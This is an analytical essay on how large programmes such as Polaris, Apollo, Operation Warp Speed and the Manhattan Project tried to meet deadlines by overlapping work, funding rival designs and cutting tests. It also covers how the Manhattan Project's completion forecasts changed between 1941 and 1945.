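The navy's radar, an invented example, has even odds of being ready by 2034, but the programme has promised it for 2032. To save two years, the navy could install a simpler radar first and add the rest later. It could pay two firms to develop rival designs and take whichever is ready first. It could start building sets before testing finishes, or cut testing. It could also spend more on overtime, staff and factory space. Programmes in a hurry usually do several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell how much time each saved.

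### Polaris: sending the interim missile to sea

According to Watson's *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*, the Polaris programme began in December 1956 with two deadlines. The Navy planned to have an interim missile, Polaris A, on a submarine by 1 January 1963. It would fly 1,200 nautical miles, and the submarine would have to surface to fire it. Its successor, Polaris B, would follow by 1 January 1965, with a range of 1,500 miles and the ability to launch under water. In July 1957 a panel of outside experts reported to the Navy that Polaris A was on track, but that Polaris B needed a better propellant than any that existed, which threatened its schedule.

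The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Navy responded by making Polaris A, renamed the A1, its first operational missile. It kept the 1,200-mile range but added underwater launch. Watson gives June 1961 as the new date. But in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, a report on progress during December 1957, the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, expected the first submarine and its missiles to be complete earlier, in October 1960.

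The Navy had no time to build a missile submarine from scratch. According to *Lockheed UGM-27 Polaris*, the Navy added a missile section to the Scorpion, an attack submarine already under construction, which became the USS George Washington. The first test missile failed in September 1958, and five more failed before the first complete success in April 1959. The George Washington left on patrol with 16 missiles on 15 November 1960, a few weeks after the date in McElroy's letter.

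Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* says this was "a full five years ahead of the original schedule". That compares the first missile with the date for the full capability, and even then the gap is only a little over four years. Comparing like with like gives a smaller figure:

| Capability | Date planned in 1957 | Actual date | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200-mile missile at sea | January 1963 | November 1960 | 25 |
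| 1,500-mile missile at sea | January 1965 | June 1962 | 30 |

So the Navy sped up the programme by two years or more for both missiles, but lost 300 miles of range for about 19 months. This mattered less than it might have, because the targets were cities. *NWAS Polaris Part 3*, on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, explains that the A1 could reach Leningrad from the Norwegian Sea, although a submarine aiming at Moscow would have had to enter a more dangerous part of the Barents Sea.

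The reduced first version worked partly because the Navy was already developing its replacement. The longer-range A2 made its first successful flight five days before the George Washington's first patrol. Its engineers put a new propellant in the second stage but kept the proven one in a longer first stage, to avoid making too many radical changes at once. The 2,500-mile A3 followed in 1964. According to FAS's *Polaris A1*, the Navy retired the A1 in October 1965, after less than five years of service, and refitted all five A1 submarines for the A3.

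### The warhead's faulty safety device

The Polaris warhead, the W47, had a worse problem. When the United States stopped nuclear tests in November 1958, Livermore had not managed to make the warhead safe if its explosive accidentally went off at a single point. The laboratory added a mechanical safety device instead. According to Naval Gazing, this was a neutron-absorbing wire in the bomb's core, which a motor pulled out when the crew armed the weapon.

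The mechanism later corroded. According to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), it failed to finish arming in many of the warheads inspected, so "a large fraction" of the W47s would be duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. Livermore eventually replaced the part of the warhead that sets off the main explosion with a design that was safe without the wire.

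Miller and colleagues attribute the device to the test moratorium and don't mention the deadline. This explanation suited them because they worked at Livermore and were arguing for continued nuclear testing. Naval Gazing blames the rush to test the warhead before the moratorium and to get it into service. Both explanations are probably right. American testing resumed in September 1961, so a programme still aiming for January 1963 would have had more than a year to test a safer design. The 1960 deadline removed that chance, although nobody in 1958 could have known when testing would resume.

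The fault also shows why it is hard to judge a fast programme when it delivers. The submarine and its missiles were at sea almost on time, and in May 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris whose warhead exploded as intended, but other warheads had a defect that emerged only as they aged.

### Paying for rival designs

President Eisenhower's administration also tried to protect its missile dates by paying for duplicates. It had two intercontinental missiles, Atlas and Titan, and two of medium range, Thor and Jupiter. (The wartime atomic bomb project had pursued several routes at once for the same reason.)

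Developing rival designs has the opposite effect to merge bias, because the programme has to wait only for the first one to be ready. Ignoring the hardware path, the radar's signal processor takes 22 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9 months. Suppose a second firm develops another processor with the same average and standard deviation, and the two firms' delays are independent. The chance that at least one is ready within 19 months rises from 15% to about 28%, and the 80% date moves from 24.5 months to about 22.4. The navy would pay roughly twice as much to bring the 80% date forward by two months, and it would gain less if both firms relied on the same unproven semiconductor.

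A rival programme protects the date only if it is nearly as far along as the first. In his letter, McElroy expected Atlas in June 1959 and Titan, the one ballistic missile programme that the Pentagon hadn't accelerated, in July 1961. The first Atlas missiles became operational in September 1959 and the first Titans in April 1962. Had Atlas failed, Titan would still have given the Air Force a missile, but nearly three years after the date it wanted.

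Duplicating one risky part costs much less than duplicating the system. The Polaris A2 needed a new way to steer its second stage because the hotter exhaust from the new propellant cracked and jammed the existing device. In June 1958 the Navy began supporting an alternative second stage with a rotating nozzle. It tested the nozzle in February 1959 and adopted the design for the A2 soon afterwards.

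### Apollo: a deadline with two years of slack

NASA was considering a Moon landing before anyone set a deadline for one. NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959) record that George Low, then in charge of human spaceflight at headquarters, recommended a landing as the long-range objective, partly because it would be "easier to sell". The date came from the competition with the Soviet Union. When President Kennedy asked for a space project the United States could win, Johnson's *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) suggested a landing by 1966 or 1967. NASA's *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, a study begun days later, set out a plan for 1967.

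A draft of Kennedy's speech also gave 1967 as the date, but NASA's leaders asked for more time. On 25 May 1961 he committed the country to a landing "before this decade is out". At that point the United States had put one man in space, for 15 minutes, and NASA wouldn't decide how to land on the Moon for another year. The change of wording was probably the easiest schedule protection in the programme, because NASA could keep working towards 1967 while the president had promised only 1969.

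The following year, Kennedy asked what it would take to land in late 1966. James Webb, NASA's administrator, replied by letter (NASA, 1962). He gave the late-1967 target odds "no better than fifty-fifty" but thought the odds of landing within the decade were "excellent". He described the target as difficult but possible, and chosen to ensure "a driving effort". This was the arrangement recommended for the radar, with a tight date inside the programme and a looser one outside it.

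Webb also gave a price for each earlier date:

| Target for first landing | Months gained | Extra money needed in fiscal 1963 and 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1967 (existing plan) | 0 | None |
| Mid-1967 | 6 | $427 million |
| Late 1966 | 12 | About $1.7 billion |

The first six months would have cost $427 million, or about $71 million a month, and the next six about $212 million a month. Some of the $427 million was for equipment that NASA would otherwise have bought a year later, so the actual cost of the first six months would have been lower and the difference between the two periods larger. A late 1966 date would also have raised costs from 1965 to 1967 by 10 to 15%.

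To land in 1966, NASA would have needed extra money, and it would also have had to test all the rocket's stages in parallel, develop alternative components at the same time, and have contractors work double and triple shifts. The schedule would have left no room for a significant test or flight failure. Webb offered to adopt it if Kennedy decided it was in the national interest, but Kennedy didn't ask Congress for the extra money.

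### Testing the whole rocket at once

In less than a year, NASA's internal estimate of the odds of landing by the end of the decade fell from excellent to poor, while the public date stayed the same. George Mueller took over human spaceflight in September 1963 and asked two experienced engineers at headquarters, John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, for a private assessment. They expected the first landing attempt in late 1971 and gave about one chance in ten of landing within the decade.

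Mueller responded mainly by changing the flight tests. The Saturn V Moon rocket had three stages. Its designers had planned to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages, then add the real ones one at a time over several flights. At the end of October Mueller ordered them to fly all three stages, with a spacecraft, on the first launch. The Air Force had used this "all-up" method on its missiles.

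Testing all three stages together from the first flight can take fewer flights than adding them one at a time. Suppose each stage has an 80% chance of working on any flight, and engineers learn nothing from failures. The whole rocket then works 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it needs about two flights on average to succeed once. Testing one stage, then two, then all three, and repeating each step until it succeeds, takes nearly five. Step-by-step testing also uses up flights on a rocket that nobody intends to use, since one with dummy stages has a different weight and shape. Its advantages are that failures are easier to trace and destroy less equipment. NASA reduced the risk of testing all the stages together by firing each one on the ground first, so ground tests replaced some of the flight tests.

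The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the first stage vibrated badly, two engines in the second stage shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart, which it would need to do to send astronauts to the Moon. NASA traced the faults, tested the repairs on the ground, and put three men on the next Saturn V.

### The fire and the early trip to the Moon

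On 27 January 1967 a fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad, killing Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at high pressure, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew couldn't get out. The investigators criticised the wiring, the flammable materials and the quality of the work. It is harder to say how far the deadline was to blame, because NASA had chosen to use pure oxygen since the earlier Mercury flights. But nobody had classified the rehearsal as dangerous, and a less hurried programme might have reconsidered that.

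The Apollo 1 crew had been due to fly in February 1967. After the fire, NASA redesigned the cabin and hatch, and the first crewed Apollo flight took place in October 1968, about 20 months late. The delay didn't push the landing back by as much, because the Saturn V and the lunar lander weren't ready either. In activity-network terms, the fire used up slack on one path while work continued on the others.

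The lander was still behind schedule in the summer of 1968. NASA had planned to test it in Earth orbit on the next crewed flight, and waiting for it would have delayed every later mission. In August Low, by then manager of the Apollo spacecraft programme, proposed sending the command module to the Moon without a lander. The crew could then test navigation and communications at that distance, which NASA had to do eventually. Reports that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon made the plan more appealing.

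Apollo 8 orbited the Moon on 24 December 1968. Its flight shows that reordering tests can save time without dropping any of them, but the new order also added danger. The crew were the first people to fly on a Saturn V, and they depended on a single engine to get home. They also had no lander, which Apollo 13's crew used as a lifeboat in 1970 after an explosion disabled the main spacecraft.

Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Webb's letter makes it possible to see where the time had gone:

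| Event | Planned in October 1962 | Actual | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of the Saturn V | April 1966 | November 1967 | 19 |
| First crew on the smaller Saturn IB | May 1966 | October 1968 | 29 |
| First crew on the Saturn V | June 1967 | December 1968 | 18 |
| First landing | Late 1967 | July 1969 | About 19 |

Nearly all of the final delay had happened by the Saturn V's first flight. From then on, NASA kept close to the intervals it had planned in 1962, despite the fire and the bad second launch. Mueller's method and the Apollo 8 decision probably both helped, since a longer series of test flights or a wait for the lander would have lengthened those intervals.

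*Space Exploration in the United States* (2019) describes the deadline as "very nearly missed". NASA had used about 19 months of the two years between the target and the deadline when Apollo 11 landed. That left time for one more attempt, since Apollo 12 flew in November. Without the slack in Kennedy's wording, the programme would have been a year and a half late. In 1973 NASA put the cost of Apollo at $25.4 billion, which includes the five later landings.

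### Operation Warp Speed: making the vaccine before the results

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 to get a Covid-19 vaccine to the public within months. The mumps vaccine, the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years in the 1960s. A company normally tests a vaccine on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then on many thousands. It usually waits for good results before paying for large-scale production, because most candidates fail.

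Warp Speed overlapped these steps. Moderna gave its vaccine to its first volunteer in March 2020, began its second phase of trials in May, and started its large final trial on 27 July. Manufacturers prepared to make the vaccine during the trials. The government backed six candidates based on three technologies, so that a flaw in one technology wouldn't stop the rest. By the autumn the operation's budget had grown to about $18 billion.

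The final trials were large, with about 30,000 participants in Moderna's and about 44,000 in Pfizer's. US regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Johnson & Johnson's followed in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. They never authorised the other two, from AstraZeneca and Sanofi. Backing six candidates produced two vaccines in time for the first date, and the government couldn't have known in May which two they would be.

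The operation did less well against its own numbers:

| Target | Promised for | Result at that date | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million doses delivered | January 2021 | About 50 million distributed | Around the end of April 2021 |
| 20 million people given a first dose | End of December 2020 | About 2.8 million recorded | Late January 2021 |

In an early official fact sheet, the government aimed to deliver all 300 million doses by January. In a later version, it promised 300 million doses, with only the initial doses available by January. It missed the first target by about three months but comfortably met the second.

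Manufacturing explains much of the shortfall in doses, but late funding also held back vaccinations. States and pharmacies had to give the injections, and Congress provided most of the money for this only at the end of December. By then about 12 million doses had been distributed, more than four times the number of people vaccinated. The official count of vaccinations lagged by some days, so the true gap was smaller. The operation had planned least for giving the injections, and this became the slowest step once development and production sped up.

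Warp Speed also had advantages that a manager can't arrange. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill to compare the vaccine with the placebo, and infections were rising fast that autumn. Pfizer's final analysis used only 170 cases, 162 of them among people who had received the placebo. Scientists had also spent years studying messenger RNA vaccines and the proteins of related coronaviruses. This fits Tate's observation that a programme can get a big advance quickly only if somebody has already paid to develop the technology. His example is the Predator drone, which went from a demonstration project into service but was fragile at first and needed sturdier successors.

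The fast Covid-19 vaccine trials left some questions open. Regulators asked for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose, which was too short to show how long protection would last. In April 2021 they paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reported cases of a rare clotting disorder in nearly seven million doses. Waiting longer would have shown how long protection lasted, but a trial of 44,000 people would almost certainly have missed such a small clotting risk however long it ran.

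### When overlapping pays

Starting production early is a bet that the tests won't reveal a serious fault. Suppose the navy builds six radars while testing is still under way and gains 12 months. At $8 million for each month of delay avoided, that is worth $96 million. If the tests find a fault, rebuilding costs $40 million per radar, or $240 million in all, and the navy loses the 12 months it gained. The bet breaks even when the chance of a fault is

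96 ÷ (96 + 240) = 29%

If the navy builds 12 radars before the tests finish, rebuilding them would cost $480 million, and the break-even chance of a fault falls to 17%. The navy can reduce the risk by building fewer radars early, or by first running the tests most likely to find a fault. It should also start with the parts least likely to change.

Vaccines suit this approach unusually well. In January 2021 Covid-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day, so each month saved mattered a great deal. If a vaccine failed its trial, the manufacturer could throw away the doses it had already made. The government first ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, about $20 each, and would pay only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Rushing production still caused losses. In early 2021 a factory in Baltimore ruined about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by mixing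 up ingredients.

An aircraft or a ship is a much worse candidate. It costs too much to throw away, so the owner has to modify it to fix a fault, often while crews are waiting to use it. Each unit built before the fault is found adds to the cost, as happened with the F-35 fighter. Software faults are cheaper to fix, as long as the installed computers can run the new version.

By the same reasoning, a test is worth skipping only if its result wouldn't change what anyone does, or if any fault it would reveal can be repaired cheaply later. When the Army cut short the Rifleman Radio's tests, it found the same faults again at a later, more expensive stage.

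### How far money can shorten the work

Webb's prices rose steeply as the date moved earlier, and studies of software projects have found a similar pattern. In Putnam's model, finishing a project in less than its natural duration costs more because of rework. Tate adds that taking longer also costs more, because people are underused, and that there is a minimum duration that no amount of money can reduce. For a complex project, this minimum isn't far below the natural duration.

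In Putnam's equation, effort is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the schedule, for the same software and productivity. Cutting the schedule by 10% therefore raises the effort by about 52% (1 ÷ 0.9⁴), and cutting it by 25% more than triples it. COCOMO II, the standard model that Tate used to estimate software schedules, adds only 43% for a 25% cut and doesn't allow for a larger one. In both models, shortening a schedule makes the work more expensive and is possible only up to a limit, but their estimates differ so much that a manager shouldn't budget from either without checking it against the organisation's own projects.

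NASA's estimate for 1966 is closer to COCOMO II. Landing a year earlier would have cut about 19% from the five years remaining. It would have raised direct spending on the landing by about 31% in the first two years and 10 to 15% afterwards. The comparison is limited because rockets aren't software. Webb's figures also assumed that nothing important would fail, so the real cost would probably have been higher.

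Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding staff to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, and the people who train them have to stop their own work. Coordination also becomes harder, because a team of six has 15 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, while a team of ten has 45.

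Suppose six engineers are writing the radar's software and the manager adds four more. For the first two months, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of one existing engineer's time, so the team produces four person-months of work a month instead of six. After that, it produces ten person-months a month.

| Work left (person-months) | Time with six people (months) | Time after adding four (months) |
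|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.4 |

Under these assumptions, adding people helps only if the original team has more than three months of work left. Any time lost to coordination raises that threshold. Brooks's rule is therefore too strong when managers discover a delay early, but they often add people near the end, when they can no longer deny the delay and the rule is most likely to hold.

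For hardware, the best evidence of a limit is Bearden's finding that nearly all the space probes that failed had been rushed. That finding supports checking a compressed schedule against the complexity of the system. It doesn't prove that haste caused the failures, because in the 1990s NASA deliberately built probes both faster and more cheaply. Small budgets could have caused the same failures by leaving too few people to check the work.

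Extra money also helps only when it is spent on the critical path. Tate argues that immature technology or a very large amount of new software on that path can delay a programme even with perfect management and ample funds.

### What each programme gave up

| Programme | Fixed date | Result | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | October 1960 | First patrol in November 1960 | 300 miles of range until June 1962, and the chance to test a safer warhead after the moratorium |
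| Atlas and Titan | June 1959 for Atlas | Atlas operational in September 1959 | The cost of a second missile programme, which was too far behind to protect the date |
| Apollo | End of 1969 | Landed in July 1969 | About 19 of its 24 months of slack, step-by-step flight tests of the rocket, and a lifeboat on the first trip to the Moon |
| Operation Warp Speed | 300 million doses by January 2021 | About 50 million distributed by the end of that month | Most of the promised quantity, long-term data before authorisation, and money spent on vaccines the country never used |

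## How wartime programmes revised their dates

The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to forecast when a bomb would be ready, because no president gave them a deadline as Kennedy did for Apollo. Even so, people often cite the project, which finished during the Second World War, as proof that a programme can meet a date if the need is great enough. The leaders revised their forecast several times between 1941 and 1945. Many of their secret reports are now public, so we can see how wrong each forecast was and what news led to the next one.

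A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest took enormous plants. Plutonium had to be made in nuclear reactors, which were then called piles. There were two designs. In the *gun* design, a short cannon inside the bomb fires one piece of the material into another. In the *implosion* design, explosives squeeze a ball of the material until it is dense enough to explode.

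### The expected date from 1941 to 1945

| Forecast | Expected date | News behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941, British MAUD committee | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | Calculations that about 10 kg of uranium-235 would explode | About 19 months late |
| June 1942, Bush and Conant | A bomb by early 1944 | Good results from one way of separating uranium | 16 to 19 months late |
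| December 1942, Bush's committee | A "good chance" of production at one bomb a month by mid-1945 | A bomb needs about 25 kg, and three methods are still in the running | About a month late |
| August 1944, Groves to Marshall | Implosion bombs in April to June 1945, a uranium gun bomb by 1 August | The gun design won't work with plutonium | Implosion bomb over a month late, gun bomb on time |
| 23 April 1945, Groves to Stimson | Gun bomb about 1 August, implosion test in early July, implosion bombs from late August | Implosion needs more material than hoped | Gun bomb on time, test on 16 July, implosion bomb early |
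| 24 July 1945, Groves to Marshall | Gun bomb 1–10 August, implosion bombs about 6 August and on 24 August | The test has succeeded | Attacks on 6 and 9 August |
| 10 August 1945, Groves to Marshall | Next implosion bomb after 17 or 18 August | Four days gained in manufacture | Japan surrendered first |

The earliest American forecast was one of the best. In May 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reviewed the research for the government. Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945". This disappointed Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project* that Bush wanted evidence that the research would be useful if the United States soon went to war. The committee's forecast was partly lucky, because it discussed bombs only in terms of slow neutrons, which would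 probably have blown the metal apart before much of it could react.

Two months later Bush received a draft of a much more encouraging report from a group of scientists in Britain, code-named the MAUD committee. It concluded that about 10 kg of uranium-235 would make a bomb. The passage about timing, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, gives the end of 1943 as the date. The chemical company ICI supplied that date after consulting an engineer at another firm, and it assumed no major difficulty "of an entirely unforeseen character".

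By March 1942 Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, had produced enriched samples of uranium with an electromagnetic method, and Bush told President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944. In June Bush and his deputy, James Conant, forecast one by early 1944. They couldn't yet tell which of four ways of making material for the bomb would work best, so they proposed pursuing all four. Conant feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to the Nuclear Museum, he warned that if the bomb could decide the war, a delay of three months "might be fatal".

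The forecast changed most in the following six months. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) gave two reasons in December. In June the scientists had thought that a bomb would need 5 to 10 kg of material, but they now thought that this amount wouldn't explode at all and that an efficient bomb would need about 25 kg. The planners had also hoped to narrow the four methods to one or two by this point, but they had dropped only one. The project therefore needed bigger plants and more kinds of plant.

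Bush's committee gave odds instead of a single date. It saw an "extremely small" chance of producing one bomb per month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance before July 1945. The summary on the report's opening pages was less cautious. It put the start of production at about the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945, a date to which the main text gave only the middle of its three odds. Someone who read only the summary would have expected a bomb about six months earlier than someone who read the main text. A day after the report, Bush told Roosevelt that the schedule allowed for enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945.

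In June 1943 Bush gave Roosevelt a date of early January 1945 and warned that it could move earlier or later. A month later Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, reported that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the project, responded by doubling the size of the electromagnetic plant.

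The next big revision followed a discovery about plutonium. Plutonium from the piles contained a second form of the element that gives off stray neutrons, which in a gun would make the two pieces start to react and melt before they came together. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944, although implosion then seemed unlikely to work. On 7 August Groves gave a new timetable to General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. He forecast small implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well and, with more confidence, a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945.

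In April 1945 Groves told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that the gun bomb was still due about 1 August, but that hopes of an implosion bomb by late spring had "been dissipated by scientific difficulties" (Groves, 1945, *Atomic Fission Bombs*). After the successful implosion test in July, he expected the gun bomb to be ready between 1 and 10 August and the first implosion bomb about 6 August (Groves, 1945, *Plan of Operations*).

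The gun bomb was ready on the Pacific island of Tinian by about 1 August, but bad weather delayed the attack on Hiroshima until the 6th. The implosion bomb was dropped on Nagasaki on the 9th, two days earlier than planned, because forecasters expected the weather to get worse. On 10 August the War Department moved the next bomb forward from 24 August to the first good weather after 17 or 18 August (War Department, 1945).

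### How wrong the forecasts were

Taking 1 August 1945 as the date when the first usable bomb was ready, the errors are:

| Forecast | Months expected | Months taken | Schedule growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD, July 1941 | 29.5 | 48.5 | 64% |
| June 1942 | 18.5 to 21.5 | 37.5 | 74 to 103% |
| December 1942, summary | 24.5 | 31.5 | 29% |
| December 1942, main text | 30.5 | 31.5 | 3% |
| August 1944, gun bomb | 12 | 12 | 0% |

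The June 1942 forecast was the worst, with an overrun of roughly 75 to 100%, close to the average that Gray found for British programmes in peacetime. The date in the main text of the December 1942 forecast was only about a month too early, even though the bomb was still two and a half years away. The date in its summary had an overrun of 29%, close to the 31% average for the American programmes in Dwyer's record.

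Much of the delay against MAUD's date came from starting late. The committee assumed that work on a plant would begin soon, but Roosevelt didn't approve full-scale construction until 28 December 1942. It then took 31 months to produce a usable bomb, close to the 29.5 months that MAUD had allowed from its report. The match is partly luck, because the Americans had done another 17 months of research by then and spent far more than MAUD expected.

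Most of the early errors came from estimates of how much material a bomb needed. In November 1941 Compton's committee estimated that the smallest amount that would explode was between 2 and 100 kg. The range was so wide because nobody had enough enriched uranium to measure the amount. By June 1942 the planners were working with 5 to 10 kg. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kg of uranium, of which roughly 50 kg was uranium-235, which was within the 1941 range but well above the 1942 one. If the planners had worked out a date for 50 kg as well as for 5, they would have known in 1942 that early 1944 was a best case.

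The December forecast was probably better than a guess. Before writing it, the committee had a team of industrial engineers inspect the laboratories and judge whether the methods would work in a factory. Three of them came from the chemical company DuPont, which had already told Groves that plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945 at the earliest, and probably wouldn't be. The engineers had built large plants before and had less reason to favour a particular method than Lawrence, who thought his own might produce a bomb in 1944.

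But the forecast was also right because several errors cancelled out. It didn't allow for another rise in the material requirement or the failure of the plutonium gun, and the project made up for these setbacks by building more. In December 1942 Bush's committee put the total cost at about $400 million, while warning that too much was unknown for an exact figure. By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, and this 450% increase kept the date nearly the same.

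### Whether there was material for six bombs

Bush had also forecast enough material for six bombs by the end of June 1945, and the project missed this target. By then it had not finished a single bomb. The first six would have been:

1. the implosion device tested on 16 July
2. the gun bomb used on 6 August
3. the implosion bomb used on 9 August
4. the implosion bomb due on 17 or 18 August
5. the first bomb due in September
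6. the second bomb due in September.

In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, General Groves (1945) forecast three or four bombs for September. If he was right, the sixth bomb would have been ready around mid-September. Its material had to be ready a few weeks earlier, so the project was about two months late in producing the promised quantity.

Counting bombs also makes the plants look more productive than they were. In 1942 the planners allowed 25 kg of uranium-235 or 15 kg of plutonium for each bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used enough uranium-235 for two bombs by that standard, but an implosion bomb needed only about 6 kg of plutonium. The first four bombs together contained material for a little over three bombs by the 1942 standard, so a better design made up for some of the shortfall in production.

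Bush's committee thought that one bomb might not be enough and wanted a powerful bomb "plus the ability to follow it up with others". With the gun design alone, the project would have met its date but had no second bomb for months. In April 1945 Groves expected a second gun bomb only before the end of the year, and further ones about every 60 days. Implosion made a second attack possible three days after the first.

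### Why the August date held

According to Gosling, only the most optimistic people in the project in the summer of 1944 would have predicted, as Groves did, that a bomb would be ready by August 1945, in time to affect the war. One plant kept breaking down, another lacked a crucial part, and the piles didn't have enough fuel. The project met the date partly because Groves stopped treating the different methods of producing bomb material as competing options.

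Groves had begun three large plants because he expected at least one method to fail. All three ran into trouble. He had demanded that the first unit of the electromagnetic plant be running by 1 July 1943, although its design was still changing. To save time, he skipped the usual small trial plant. When workers started the first unit that autumn, its vacuum tanks leaked and its magnets short-circuited, and in December he shut it down. The first four units didn't run together until April 1944, four months late. Meanwhile, the gas diffusion plant, which was meant to separate uranium by pumping it through a very fine barrier, had no barrier that worked well enough.

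Oppenheimer then suggested using a fourth method, thermal diffusion, which the Navy was developing separately. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but even slightly enriched uranium was useful to the electromagnetic plant. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation, when the Navy's plant had 100. By early 1945 the thermal and gas diffusion plants were both feeding slightly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant, which completed the enrichment.

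Rival designs for a radar's signal processor help only if one of them works completely, because one team can't use half of the other's processor. But partly enriched uranium from one plant was useful to another, so several partial successes together produced enough material for a bomb. Managers who fund rival designs can ask at the start whether an unfinished one could still be useful.

The gun bomb also kept its date because the project never tested a complete one. Los Alamos froze the design in February 1945. Field tests had gone well, and the physicists were confident enough to skip a full test. A full test would also have used up the only bomb and, with the second not due until late in the year, could have delayed the first attack by up to five months.

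Using the uranium gun bomb without first testing it was a reasonable risk. Guns were familiar technology, and as early as December 1942 the physicists had put the probability that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better. They were much less sure about implosion, so they accepted that a test would delay the next implosion bomb. Plutonium also became available faster than uranium-235, so the delay was weeks rather than months.

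Giving up the plutonium gun removed an apparent short cut, but it also stopped Los Alamos from spending more time on a design that couldn't work. Within weeks Oppenheimer had reorganised the laboratory around implosion. Work on the uranium gun continued largely unaffected, since it needed a lower speed and less pure material. Groves could then give Marshall an early date that depended on experiments and a later one that he thought much safer. Implosion missed the early date by more than a month, which mattered little because the gun bomb met the later one.

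DuPont had built extra fuel tubes into the plutonium piles, over the objections of some scientists who thought the company too cautious. The first full-scale pile started in September 1944 but shut itself down within two days because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbed the neutrons needed to keep it going. The extra tubes allowed the engineers to raise the power enough to overcome the effect, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium in February 1945. Without the tubes, DuPont would probably have had to build new piles. Margin in the hardware, rather than in the schedule, protected the date from a problem that nobody had predicted.

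Groves set the August 1945 date, which held, only a year before the bomb was ready. By then the plutonium gun had failed, most of the plants' faults had come to light, and he knew far more than Bush had known in June 1942. Judging the project by that date alone makes its forecasting look better than it was.

### The Potsdam conference and the Trinity test

In March 1945 the laboratory scheduled Trinity, the test of the implosion bomb, for 4 July, and later moved it to 16 July. President Truman was due to meet Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam in mid-July, and he wanted to know before the talks whether he had the weapon.

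The test forecast had already influenced the date of the conference. Truman told Stimson in June that he had put off the meeting until mid-July to give the project more time. Once he had agreed the date with the other leaders, their governments' plans depended on it, and the forecast became a need date for Los Alamos. Oppenheimer later testified that he and Groves had been under very great pressure to carry out the test before the leaders met.

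The pressure probably affected the choice of day most. Jack Hubbard, the project's meteorologist, had recommended later days in July, when he expected better weather. Heavy rain fell on the night of the test, and it could have brought radioactive material down on people nearby. The Army stood ready to evacuate the surrounding area. At 3:30 in the morning Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the test from 4:00 to 5:30. The rain stopped at 4:00, and the bomb exploded on time, the day before the conference opened.

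Waiting for better weather would have delayed the Trinity test by only a few days, and Truman would still have had the result during the Potsdam Conference, which lasted until 2 August. The pressure to test in time for the conference therefore gave him the result several days earlier, with some extra danger from fallout. It can't explain why the plutonium, explosives and trained staff were ready in July, because the laboratory had been working towards a July test since March.

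In April Groves predicted that an implosion bomb would be equivalent to 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. After the test he estimated that it had released as much energy as 21,000 to 24,000 tons. The uncertainty about whether the bomb would work, and how well, was therefore much larger than the remaining uncertainty about when it would be ready.

### Urgency after Germany's defeat

The main reason to hurry in 1942 was that Germany might build a bomb first. Bush's committee thought Germany could be six months or a year ahead, but admitted it had almost no real information. In November 1944 American investigators in Europe found evidence that the German programme had never got beyond research. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the first bomb was ready.

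Work on the bomb didn't slow down. By the summer of 1944 Groves and his advisers were already thinking of Japan as the target, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that Japan had always been the expected target. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fear of a German bomb that drove the project in its first years. Groves later recalled that Roosevelt had asked him in December 1944 about using the bomb against Germany, but neither man's records from the time mention it.

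After the threat of a German bomb had gone, the United States had new reasons to finish its own. It planned to invade Japan in November 1945, and its leaders hoped that the bomb would make the invasion unnecessary. Some of them also expected it to strengthen their position with the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy, using the bomb to end the war would also justify the years of work and the vast expense. A few scientists reconsidered, including Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed.

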